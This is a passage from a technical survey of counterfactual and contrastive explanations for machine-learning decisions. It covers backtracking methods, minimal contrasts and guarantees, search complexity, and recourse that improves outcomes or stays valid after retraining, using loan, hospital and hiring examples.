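Von Kügelgen and colleagues state that their framework can reproduce a variant of the 2017 method. The variant holds some features at their actual values and finds the most probable values for the rest. For the loan applicant, this gives the two feature-based answers in the table. The variant selects the higher balance because it requires the smaller change to the background. The 2017 method compares the inputs instead, so it may select the higher salary.

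Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, obtain an exact match. Their method, BRACE, looks for the input x\* with the desired decision that minimises

d(x, x\*) + λ d(u, u\*)

The background u\* produces x\*, and λ sets the weight given to changes in the background. With λ = 0, the formula gives the nearest input. As λ grows without limit, only the distance between backgrounds matters. Fatemi and colleagues show that, for any λ, the result is also the most probable answer under a backtracking conditional whose probabilities fall exponentially as the sum in the formula increases.

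The 2017 method is therefore a special case, as claimed, but mainly because the conditional can take almost any form. In the loan model, every combination of salary and balance can be produced by some pair of background terms, so keeping the equations rules out nothing. A conditional that depends only on the distance between inputs ignores the causal links. The 2017 method is just as much a special case of intervention, since setting every feature by hand overrides all the equations between them.

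### Experiments with photographs and loan records

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) made the computation practical for images. Its method, DeepBC, represents each causal equation with a neural network that can be run backwards, at least approximately, to recover the background terms. It then searches for the smallest squared change in those terms that produces the requested event. The search typically takes about five steps, each of which replaces the networks with a linear approximation and solves the resulting problem directly.

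The first DeepBC experiment used images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter. When the requested change was a brighter digit, DeepBC also made the digit thicker, while an intervention produced thin, bright digits unlike those in the data. When the requested change was a thicker digit, the two methods gave matching results, because thickness has no causes in the model.

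The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities with labels for age, gender, beard and baldness. Kladny and colleagues made 500 random requests for a change in one attribute and compared the methods on three scores, where lower is better. The first two scores use squared changes.

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in background terms | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBC | 0.611 | 0.498 | 0.301 |
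| DeepBC with a wrong causal diagram | 0.690 | 0.504 | 0.311 |
| Intervention | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.374 |
| Nearest input, using the whole image | 0.852 | 1.286 | 0.153 |
| Nearest input, using only the attributes | 1.778 | 2.304 | 0.984 |

DeepBC scores best on only one measure, the change in background terms, which is the quantity it minimises. Kladny and colleagues present this measure as showing how well a method preserves the causal mechanisms, but using a deliberately wrong diagram gives almost as good a score. The gap widens when changes are absolute instead of squared, with 0.310 for DeepBC and 0.400 for the wrong diagram, but intervention then scores 0.314, almost the same as DeepBC.

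Fatemi and colleagues tested BRACE on the German credit data, using the same four features that Karimi and colleagues used. One rejected applicant was a 24-year-old woman who wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months. The table gives the change each method proposed for her and the resulting monthly payment.

| Method | Age | Amount | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
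| Nearest input | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Causal recourse | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

Nearest input and causal recourse give the same answer because the repayment period affects no other feature. Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE's advice is easier to follow because, with λ = 1.2, the monthly payment rises by 25% instead of 46%. They leave DeepBC out of this comparison, although its answer lowers the payment by 15%. That answer also requires her to be three years older and to borrow 37% less, so the monthly payment alone is a poor measure of how hard the advice is to follow. The recorded amounts are also not real sums of money.

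Fatemi and colleagues also prove that in linear models, BRACE can find an input at least as close to the original as the one from causal recourse, for the same distance in background terms. But they include side effects when measuring how much changes, while Karimi and colleagues count only what the person changes herself, so a closer input may take more effort to reach. Fatemi and colleagues also describe BRACE as substantially faster because it does not search through every subset of features, but they report no running times.

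### Diagnosis and advice

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine the kind of counterfactual. They recommend interventions for recourse and suggest backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision.

The loan applicant could act on her backtracking answer. Adding a fixed amount to a background term has the same result as an additive intervention, so a raise of about $9,760 and an extra $122 in savings would get her the loan. This works only because her salary actually affects her savings.

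Suppose instead that education raises both salary and savings, by amounts that leave all the numbers unchanged, and that a raise alone has no effect on savings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they turn the same background terms into the same features, even if their causal arrows differ. So the applicant would get the same answer as before. If she earned $9,760 more and saved an extra $122, her total would be only about $210,400, and the bank would refuse her again.

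The same result means that backtracking can work without knowing the direction of every arrow. It still requires the function that turns background terms into features, and data often cannot determine that function. For example, the additive and reversing models of Plečko and colleagues fit the same data but give different backtracking answers.

Whether backtracking is good for diagnosis depends on what the person wants to diagnose. A bank's application form might ask about education, which affects salary, while the bank's model gives education no weight. A backtracking explanation may be that the applicant would probably have had more education if the bank had accepted her. This could fairly describe how she came to be refused, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which data the bank used. A feature-based counterfactual is therefore often better for contesting a decision or finding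 a mistake in one entry.

Later researchers have also used backtracking for advice. Fatemi and colleagues present BRACE as a method for recourse. De Aguas and Jullum are more cautious. They prove that some backtracking explanations are equivalent to a rule for changing a person's features, but add that such a rule is recourse only if the person can act on those features, the change is effective, and the rule uses only information available before the person acts.

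*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (Peña, 2026) treats the backtracking conditional as a policy. For example, a company might subsidise home offices, offer flexible childcare or change its commuting benefits. Each policy would change employees' circumstances differently, and some employees would start working from home in response. Backtracking can then estimate the average change in productivity among those who switch. The conditional becomes a prediction about what a policy would do, which the company could check, rather than a judgement about which alternatives are similar. However, the advice is for an organisation that can change people's circumstances, and the average leaves out employees who stay in the office.

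### Varying race or gender

In one of the CelebA examples, Kladny and colleagues asked what an elderly woman would have looked like with a beard. DeepBC changed her gender, which also made her balder. "Gender" in this model is a score from a classifier trained to predict the photographs' labels. The new image therefore reflects how the labels correlate in a collection of celebrity photographs, and does not show what this woman would have been like as a man.

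Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that social categories such as race and gender mostly cannot be manipulated in the way these counterfactuals require. In their view, the approach can depend on an incoherent theory of what social categories are and can produce misleading results where the stakes are high. For example, if a loan applicant's race had been different from birth, her family, neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by employers might all have been different too. It is unclear which of these a model should treat as effects of race and which it should hold fixed so that the counterfactual is still about her.

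Backtracking may avoid this problem because it does not require intervening on race. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some researchers dispute whether race and gender are valid causes, and they suggest fairness analysis as a future use of their method. But in many causal models, race and gender have no causes. Changing the background term then has the same result as an intervention, as with thickness in the digit images. To get a different result, a modeller would have to specify what makes someone a member of a race, which is the point in dispute.

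Another response is to hold the category fixed and ask what else would have had to differ. Fatemi and colleagues do this with gender because advice to change it would be useless, and de Aguas and Jullum's scopes allow it for any background term. This avoids imagining the applicant as a member of another race, but it can hide discrimination, as the distance measure does in Baron's imagined bank.

A feature-based test is better suited to finding direct discrimination. An auditor can change the race code in a record, leave everything else alone and run the model again. The result describes the program's behavior and does not depend on what the applicant's life would have been like. However, a model that never receives race would pass this test even if it used applicants' addresses as a substitute.

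## Finding the smallest set of features that accounts for a decision

A backtracking answer usually changes several features at once, because new background terms affect everything that depends on them. Someone who asks why a bank refused her rather than accepted her may need only some of those differences. Lipton proposed a rule for choosing them in a 1990 essay. Under this rule, the Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name something that helped to cause P and that had no "corresponding event" among the events leading to Q's not happening.

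The word "corresponding" distinguishes Lipton's condition from Lewis's earlier one, which required only an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q. Lewis explained that he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, but it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's condition because the corresponding event, an invitation from Oxford, would also have happened.

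When a bank refuses a loan applicant, the condition rules out any cause of the refusal that would have been the same if the bank had accepted her. The bank's $225,000 threshold is one such cause. Her salary and her balance remain as candidates.

### Miller's definition: why a bee and not a fly

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, expressed Lipton's condition in terms of structural causal models. He started from a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Pearl, in a version that Halpern revised in 2015. Some variables' values are an actual cause of an event if they meet three conditions:

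1. The variables had those values, and the event happened.
2. With other values for those variables, and possibly with some further variables held at their actual values, the event would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Any part of an actual cause is a partial cause. A contrastive cause, in Miller's definition, pairs the actual values of some variables with alternative values of the same variables. The actual values must be a partial cause of the fact. The foil must not have occurred, and the alternative values must be a partial cause of it in some state that an intervention could bring about. Each variable's actual and alternative values must differ, which is Lipton's condition. The set of variables must be as large as the other conditions allow.

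Miller's example is a program that identifies arthropods from a table. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has no stinger and only two wings, but is otherwise the same. The program returns "unknown" for any combination not in the table, so all five features are actual causes of the answer "bee". If someone asks why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", Miller's definition picks out only the stinger and the number of wings, because those are the two features that differ.

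The number of changes needed depends on the foil. Changing any one of the five features stops the program from answering "bee". Getting it to answer "fly" requires changing both the stinger and the wings, because the program classifies an insect with four wings and no stinger as "unknown".

Miller's definition of a contrastive explanation requires the smallest set of differences, whereas his definition of a contrastive cause requires the largest. The explanation is for a particular person, represented by the set of background states she considers possible. It must account for the contrast in every such state where the cited values hold, contain nothing unnecessary, and not be something she already knows to be true.

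Miller illustrates this with an extended program that checks its answer against a label on the image. The check fails only if there is both an answer and a label and the two disagree. An unlabelled picture of a spider with seven visible legs passes, because the program answers "unknown". It passed rather than failed because it has seven legs and no label. With eight legs and the label "beetle", it would have failed. Someone who already knows that the picture has no label needs to hear only about the legs. (Miller gives "spider" as the alternative label, but that would match the program's answer, and the picture would pass again.)

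### The 2023 modifications

Miller based his definition of contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's 2005 account of non-contrastive explanation, which Halpern later replaced. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that Miller's definition has the same faults as the 2005 account, and sometimes worse ones.

In the first of their forest-fire examples, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, and the person asking thinks any combination of the two is possible, including neither. The 2005 account then gives no explanation of the fire, because it requires her to be certain beforehand that the fire happened. Halpern's revised account gives the natural answers, lightning or the match.

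In the second example, the match starts a fire only if someone has also spilled benzine. The person knows that lightning struck and that there was benzine if anyone dropped a match. The 2005 account never cites the lightning alone, but adds irrelevant facts, as in "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match". Miller's contrastive version omits the lightning, and one of its answers to why there was a fire rather than no fire is that nobody dropped a match.

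McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements that avoid this answer, one using Halpern's revised account and the other using an account by the philosopher J. Borner. The accounts differ in how much they leave the listener to work out. Halpern's cites the match but not the benzine, since the listener can infer the benzine from what she knows. Borner objects that people would have to solve riddles to understand such explanations, and his account cites both.

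McAreavey and Liu also prove that all three contrastive definitions fit one template if the fact and the foil cannot both be true. In this template, a contrastive explanation combines part of an explanation of the fact with part of an explanation of the foil, keeping as many variables as possible whose values differ between the two parts. The template works with any account of ordinary explanation, so a contrastive explanation can be only as good as the account it uses.

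### Minimal contrasts and minimal guarantees

These definitions require a causal model and a description of what the listener knows, and a bank may have neither. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use only the decision model. They define two kinds of minimal set for a given input:

- A contrastive explanation, or contrast for short, is a subset-minimal set of features that could change the decision if they took other values while the rest stayed the same.
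- An abductive explanation, or guarantee, is a subset-minimal set of features whose actual values ensure the decision, whatever values the rest take.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor (a), and anyone who has both a permanent job (b) and an account with the bank (c). It refuses an applicant who has none of the three. A guarantor alone would change the decision, so {a} is a contrast. A job and an account together would also change it, but neither would alone, so {b, c} is another. A guarantor and a job would change it too, but {a, b} is not a contrast because the job is unnecessary.

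The contrasts {a} and {b, c} are both subset-minimal, but {a} has fewer features. A program that guarantees only subset-minimality may therefore return {b, c}, which has twice as many features as necessary.

There are also two guarantees, {a, b} and {a, c}. If the applicant has no guarantor and no job, the bank refuses her whether or not she has an account, so {a, b} is a guarantee. The same reasoning applies to {a, c}. Each guarantee shares at least one feature with every contrast, because a is in {a} and both b and c are in {b, c}. A set that does this is called a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the guarantees are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrasts, and vice versa. They derive this from Raymond Reiter's 1980s result about diagnosing faulty systems.

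A guarantee must share a feature with every contrast. If it shared none with some contrast, every feature in that contrast would be free to change, and the decision could change with them. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrast is a guarantee, because the features outside it do not contain a whole contrast, so changing them cannot alter the decision. A feature that can change the decision by itself, like a, therefore appears in every guarantee.

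This duality holds for contrasts with any other decision, but not for contrasts with a particular foil. In Miller's example, the only minimal change from "bee" to "fly" is {stinger, wings}, whose minimal hitting sets are {stinger} and {wings}. Having a stinger rules out "fly" but does not guarantee "bee", which requires all five features.

### How programs use the duality

To find one contrast, a program can start by letting every feature vary and then fix the features at their actual values one at a time. After each step, a solver checks whether the other decision is still possible. If it is, the feature stays fixed. If not, the program frees it again. The order in which the program tries the features determines which contrast the refused applicant gets. If it tries a first, it can fix a, because approval is still possible through b and c. Fixing either b or c as well would rule out approval,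 so both stay free and the contrast is {b, c}. If the program starts with b and c instead, it can fix both, and the contrast is {a}.

Faster methods need a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Every known method for finding a guarantee needs, in the worst case, a number of checks proportional to the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore list all the contrasts and guarantees together, using each kind to find the other. In the bank's case, their method could run like this:

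1. The program has no contrasts yet, so it proposes the empty set as a guarantee. The solver finds an approved applicant, and from that case the program extracts the contrast {a}.
2. The smallest set that hits {a} is {a} itself. The solver finds that someone without a guarantor can still get approval, which leads to the contrast {b, c}.
3. The program proposes {a, b}, which hits both contrasts. The solver finds no approved applicant who lacks both a and b, so this is a guarantee.
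4. The program proposes {a, c}, which is also a guarantee. Every other set that hits both contrasts contains one of these two, so the list is complete.

Finding a smallest hitting set can itself be hard. But *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that finding contrasts first and then computing their hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision.

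Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on six datasets, using models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On average, a contrast contained between 1.4 and 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and a guarantee between 1.9 and 7.5. For five of the datasets, listing every contrast and guarantee for one person took under three seconds on average. The German credit data took 17 seconds on average and 193 at most, because each customer had about 67 contrasts and 59 guarantees. All of these contrasts are subset-minimal, so minimality alone does little to determine which one to give a customer.

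The full list can help the people who build the model. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from fake ones generated by a neural network. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge of the image was often enough to change the classification. Some of the fake images had stray grey pixels there, and the model had learned to use this defect instead of the shape of the digit.

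### How hard the search is for different models

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if that time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking an answer can require searching through a huge number of cases.

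*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies the computational complexity of finding the sets with the fewest features when every feature is binary.

| Model | Fewest features to change the decision | Fewest features to guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Weighted sum with a threshold | polynomial time | polynomial time |
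| Neural network with several layers | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Finding a set of features that guarantees a decision is often harder than finding a set of changes that alters it, because one example is enough to show that the changes work, while a guarantee has to hold for every combination of values the remaining features can take.

Contrasts are quick to find in a decision tree. The bank's rule can be a tree that checks first for a guarantor, then for a job, then for an account. Two paths end in approval, one requiring only a guarantor and the other requiring a job and an account. For each such path, a program lists the answers that the applicant would have to change, then discards any list that contains another. The remaining lists, {a} and {b, c}, are all the contrasts. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that this kind of direct calculation takes polynomial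 time, without using the duality. According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), the number of contrasts grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree, while the number of shortest guarantees can grow exponentially.

Models that look simpler than trees can be harder to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that finding contrasts is intractable in general for decision sets and decision lists, which are collections of if-then rules. The bank's rule in its original form is a small decision set. A refused applicant needs to satisfy only one of its rules to be approved, but an approved applicant would be refused only if every rule failed. Someone with a guarantor, a job and an account would have to lose the guarantor and one of the other two. With hundreds of overlapping rules, there may be no quick way to find the fewest losses that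 would make every rule fail.

A survey of the literature, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), finds that computing counterfactuals is hard for combinations of models, such as random forests, and for most single models. The exceptions are decision trees, decision diagrams, and models where raising a feature's value always moves the decision in the same direction. Requiring a plausible result also seems to make the problem hard. Almost all of this work assumes that each feature has only two possible values, whereas many features in a loan application are amounts of money.

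These results describe the worst case, which may be rare. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) calls it a misconception that large NP-hard problems are unsolvable. Modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, and he cites work where exact explanations of random forests took less time to compute than approximate ones. The German credit experiment partly supports him, since the solver always finished. But the models in that experiment were small, and 193 seconds may be too long for a customer waiting for an answer.

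### Smallest change or shortest explanation

Miller and Lipton wanted an explanation to cover both the fact and the foil, but a contrast lists only what would have to change. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, July 2025) presents a logic framework in which an explanation has three formulas: one specific to the fact, one specific to the foil, and one describing what they share. The shared formula must imply the fact when combined with the first formula, and the foil when combined with the second. The total length of the three formulas should be as short as these conditions allow.

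The framework has two versions for explaining a single case. In one, the formulas for the fact must describe the case completely. If the case specifies every feature, the solution changes the fewest features possible, so for the bank's applicant it would be {a}. In the other, the formulas need only give a sufficient reason for the fact, and the shortest explanation may involve more changes than necessary.

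Geibinger and colleagues show this with a bird that has a pouch under its beak, a white body and webbed feet, is large, and has no grey on its wings. One classifier calls any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. Another calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a white body with webbed feet or a grey wing. The smallest change that makes this bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make it small. But explaining that fully means also mentioning the white body and the webbed feet, which makes five conditions in total:

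- the pouch, for the pelican;
- no pouch and small size, for the seagull;
- the white body and webbed feet, which they share.

The alternative is to mention the pouch for the pelican, and no pouch, small size and a grey wing for the seagull. That uses only four conditions, so the second version selects this explanation, even though it changes three features instead of two.

Most of the problems in the framework are Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the formulas are in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". These include simplified forms of the two versions above, but Geibinger and colleagues leave the complexity of the full forms open. The problems are hard partly because a case's description may omit some features, so an explanation has to hold whatever values those features take. The researchers ran their program on small decision trees for irises, wines and types of glass, which does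 not show how it would perform on a lender's model.

### A breadth-first search on home-equity loans

An explanation is minimally contrastive if it cites only a subset-minimal set of changes that leads to the foil. The most direct way to find such a set is a breadth-first search, which tries every allowed change to one feature, then every allowed change to two, and so on until the decision changes. For the bank's applicant, it would find {a} in the first round, or {b, c} in the second if she could not get a guarantor. The first set it finds always uses the fewest features. That set is also subset-minimal, because the search would already have found any smaller set that worked.

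In 2023, two researchers tested such a search on a dataset of 5,960 home-equity loans. They trained a random forest on 12 features to predict which borrowers would default or fall seriously behind. The lender had already made these loans, so a prediction of "bad" stands in for a refusal. The search found a change that reversed the prediction for 38 of 81 borrowers, or 47%. More than 90% of the searches ended within 400 milliseconds. Successful searches averaged 80 milliseconds and unsuccessful ones 190, because a search that fails goes through more combinations before it stops.

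The researchers wanted answers fast enough for a conversation, and they achieved this partly by restricting the search. With each restriction, an answer is the smallest only among the candidates the search still considers.

The model was trained with each continuous feature sorted into four broad ranges. The search counts a move from one range to another as a single change, however large the move. For one borrower, the search's answer was to reduce the number of delinquent credit lines from 11–15 to 4–7. This changes only one feature, the fewest possible, but it could take years and a great deal of money.

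The researchers also fixed five features, including the borrower's job and years in it, and let four others only decrease. Each answer is therefore the smallest only among the changes they allowed. Lifting these limits raised the success rate, but the search took about ten times as long.

The third restriction was that the search could change only features in an anchor, a set of feature values that almost always leads to the current prediction. Another program looked for the anchor before each search. An anchor is an approximate guarantee. By the duality, a guarantee shares a feature with every contrast, but it need not contain all the features of any one contrast. If the anchor for the bank's applicant were {a, b} and she could not get a guarantor, the search could change only b and would fail, even though a job and an account together would get her the loan. Some of the 43 unsuccessful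 searches may therefore have missed a change that was allowed and sufficient.

Other programs start with a finished counterfactual and remove changes from it. *Refining Counterfactual Explanations with Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley towards Actionable Minimality* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) scores each change by its estimated contribution to the result, then keeps a set number of changes, favouring those with high scores. The method works with any model, but the shortened version may only come close to the desired result. It also depends on the original counterfactual: if that gives the applicant a job and an account, removing changes can't produce the alternative with a guarantor.

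### When features affect one another

In all these searches, leaving a feature alone is the same as holding it at its actual value, but the two differ when features are causally linked. A raise from $75,000 to $85,000 gets the loan applicant approved if her savings grow as a result. If she gets the raise but also keeps her balance at $25,000, the total is 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $210,000, and the bank refuses her. Holding the balance at its starting value is a second action, and adding it makes a sufficient plan insufficient.

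This makes it unclear how many changes the successful plan contains. She takes one action, but her new record differs from the old one in two features because her balance also rises, to $28,000. Undoing one change at a time would show that both are necessary. Without the higher balance the total is $210,000, and without the higher salary it is 75,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $215,000. A search for the fewest changed features in the final record would instead select the plan of adding $5,000 to her balance, which changes only one.

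A feature-based search can also list too few features. For the applicant whose spending rises with her income, it reports a single change, a raise of 0.5, which is enough only if she also keeps her spending from rising.

Halpern's definition of an actual cause permits both readings, because its second condition allows other variables to be held at their actual values but does not require it. The first applicant's salary therefore counts as a cause of her refusal either way. A salary of $85,000 would have been enough if her balance had changed with it, but she would have needed $100,000 if her balance had stayed the same. This difference would not appear in a minimal set of features listed without their values.

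Links between features can change which sets are minimal. Suppose the bank with the three criteria accepts guarantors only for people who hold an account, so nobody can have a without c. For the applicant who has none of the three, {a} is no longer a contrast, because it describes an impossible customer. The contrasts are now {a, c} and {b, c}, and the guarantees are {c} and {a, b}. The duality still holds, but the smallest contrast has grown from one feature to two, and the smallest guarantee has shrunk from two to one. A program that left out the rule would still recommend finding a guarantor, but the bank would reject the guarantor because the applicant has no account.

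## What happens when applicants follow the advice

The methods described so far count a change as successful if it changes the model's decision. But a lender uses its model to predict whether people will repay, and a hospital uses one to predict whether patients are ill. Someone who follows the advice may change the prediction without changing the outcome.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, use "acceptance" for a favourable decision, "improvement" for a favourable change in the outcome, and "gaming" for acceptance without improvement. In their invented example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of vaccinated visitors are free of Covid, compared with 9% of unvaccinated visitors. Whether a visitor has symptoms matches whether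 they have Covid in 95% of cases.

The model uses both vaccination and symptoms, and in practice it admits exactly the people without symptoms. Both features are causes of the prediction, but only vaccination is a cause of the outcome, while symptoms are an effect of it. The researchers set the cost of vaccination at 0.5 and the cost of suppressing symptoms, for instance with cough drops, at 0.1. Ordinary recourse therefore recommends cough drops to everyone the hospital turned away. All of them would then get in, and 95% would have Covid. Recourse through minimal interventions has the same problem, because its causal model covers the features but not the outcome.

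A feature can also predict an outcome without being a cause or an effect of it. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes a car insurer whose model rates minivans as low risk because defensive drivers tend to own them. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better rating but still drives recklessly. Following the advice can even make the outcome worse. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient who takes medication for high blood pressure. Her predicted risk of a stroke falls, but a side effect raises her actual risk.

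### Advice that has to improve the outcome

Improvement-focused recourse is the action that takes the least effort while giving the person at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of a good outcome. This condition does not include the model's decision. The search recommends changing only causes of the outcome, because changing anything else would not affect it.

There are two ways to calculate the probability of improvement. For example, an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 99.5% probability of having Covid. The individual version requires the full causal equations. These imply that any unvaccinated person with Covid would have been free of it if vaccinated, so her probability of improvement is also 99.5%. This calculation holds her background fixed, unlike the repeated exam. The group version requires only the causal diagram, ordinary data and the absence of hidden common causes.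 It compares her with people who match her on the features that vaccination doesn't affect. The example has no such features, so her probability of improvement is 91%, the figure for all vaccinated people.

König and colleagues also derive a guarantee of acceptance. Suppose that, among people who take the action, the model's average score equals the share p who have a good outcome. Accepted people score at most 1, and refused people score at most the threshold t. If the model accepts a share η, then

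p ≤ η + (1 − η)t, so η ≥ (p − t)/(1 − t)

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of applicants who follow the advice. In the hospital example, p = 0.91 guarantees an admission rate of at least 82%, and the original model would admit 87% of people after vaccination.

An ordinary model meets the condition for the group version if it predicts as well as its features allow and its training data included similar cases. Acting on causes then leaves the relation between features and outcome unchanged, if there are no hidden common causes. The individual version requires a special model that also uses the person's old record, since that record can contain information about her that the new one lacks.

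The researchers tested the method on four simulated populations, with 200 people in each of ten runs, and gave it the correct causal model. The first figure in each table cell is for ordinary causal recourse and the second is for the improvement-focused kind. Both are the individual versions, with a target of 95%. The "other models" are new fits to the original data with similar accuracy.

| Population | Outcome is good | Original model accepts | Other models accept | Average cost |
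|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 49% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 67% / 99% | 2.44 / 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | 23% / 96% | 100% / 98% | 73% / 98% | 2.18 / 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% / 98% | 100% / 98% | 66% / 98% | 0.11 / 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 99% / 95% | 0.54 / 1.97 |

In the programming population, an employer's model predicts skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Ordinary recourse recommended only improving the GitHub profile, for example by adding commits (saved changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took about 100 times as much effort by the researchers' measure. That ratio is little evidence about real programmers, because the researchers had set one step in education or experience to count as much effort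 as 50,000 commits.

Every feature in the top row is a cause, so nobody can game the model. Ordinary recourse still leaves half the people with a bad outcome, because it recommends only enough change to reach the threshold score of 0.5, which means roughly an even chance of a good outcome.

König and colleagues found that in three populations, other models still accepted about two-thirds to three-quarters of the people who followed ordinary recourse. In the Covid population, they accepted nearly all. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow such recourse.

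Outside a simulation, the causal knowledge this method needs is harder to obtain than that needed for ordinary causal recourse, because it also includes what causes repayment or skill. Freiesleben calls this the main weakness of the approach and suspects that the individual version may matter more in theory than in practice.

### What applicants may hear

An applicant who gets only improvement-focused advice never learns that a few more commits would have got her the interview. König and colleagues raise this objection themselves in their 2021 paper, noting that explanations should arguably be as faithful to the model as possible and so should reveal that people can game it.

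They reply that people who want to inspect or contest a decision should get a full explanation of the model on request, while the company should promise acceptance only for actions that improve the outcome. In the later paper, König and colleagues give the example of someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. To contest this, the person needs to know that the model would have predicted a lower risk for someone from another country.

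A company has good reason to limit what it promises. If it guarantees acceptance to applicants who game the model, it commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. If it recommends gaming without a guarantee, applicants may spend effort on something that a later model ignores. But anyone who asks for the full explanation also learns how to game the model, so limiting the promise restricts what the company promises more than what applicants can do. Some applicants may reasonably prefer gaming because it is easier, and König and colleagues accept that it may be justified when a model does something morally questionable. In the European Union, a company covered by the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling could probably not give improvement advice alone, since the right to an explanation exists largely so that people can contest decisions.

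### Whether a retrained model still accepts them

If many people follow the same advice, they change the data used to train the next model. In the hospital example, the researchers refitted the model to equal numbers of records from before and after people took cough drops. Being free of symptoms became a weaker predictor, and the new model turned away everyone who was unvaccinated. Cough drops would now work only for the vaccinated, who made up just 13% of the people the hospital had originally turned away.

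*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls a method performatively valid for a group if the best possible model refitted to new data still accepts every record in the group that the original model accepted, whatever share of that data comes from people who followed the advice. The paper proves that, without hidden common causes, a method can fail this test only because the advice changes an effect of the outcome or because the choice of advice depends on such an effect.

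They show how changing an effect can fail with an example of patients in a closed psychiatric facility who apply to spend a day outside. Higher scores mean that a patient is safer. A patient's safety on the day is her general score plus a chance term, and a quick examination measures that safety with a further chance error. The general score, the chance term and the error each follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best model averages the general score and the examination score and accepts patients whose average is at least 0. A patient with a general score of −1 and an examination score of 0 averages −0.5, so ordinary recourse could tell her to change her examination answers to score 1. The model would then estimate her chance of being safe at 50%, although it is only 16% if the chance term is new that day. Once enough patients do this, the refitted model rejects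 everyone who followed the advice and has a general score below 0.

Even advice about causes can fail if the choice of advice depends on an effect. Suppose half of the applicants for a programming job have a degree, and each applicant has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among applicants without one, only the qualified are. The model accepts all degree holders, since 55% of them are qualified, and refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

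The refused applicants all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. A degree makes only those above 0.45 qualified, or 18% of them (0.10/0.55). But once they all have degrees, their records look exactly like those of other degree holders. If they supply 20% of the new training data, the qualified share among people with such records drops to 43%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with such a record, including those who had a degree from the start. With these numbers, the same would happen if they supplied about 7% of the data.

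This example is a stronger objection to recommending causes indiscriminately than to the 2022 method. With a target of 95%, an improvement-focused search would not have recommended the degree, because so few of the refused applicants would have become qualified.

König and colleagues give two conditions, either of which ensures that advice to change only causes always remains valid. The first is that the background terms of the outcome and its effects are drawn anew after the action, as with the patient's daily condition. The second is that these terms stay the same and the new record is as informative about them as the old one. The records are equally informative if, for example, the equations are linear and simply add the background terms. They are not in the degree example, because GitHub activity reveals autonomy only in people without a degree.

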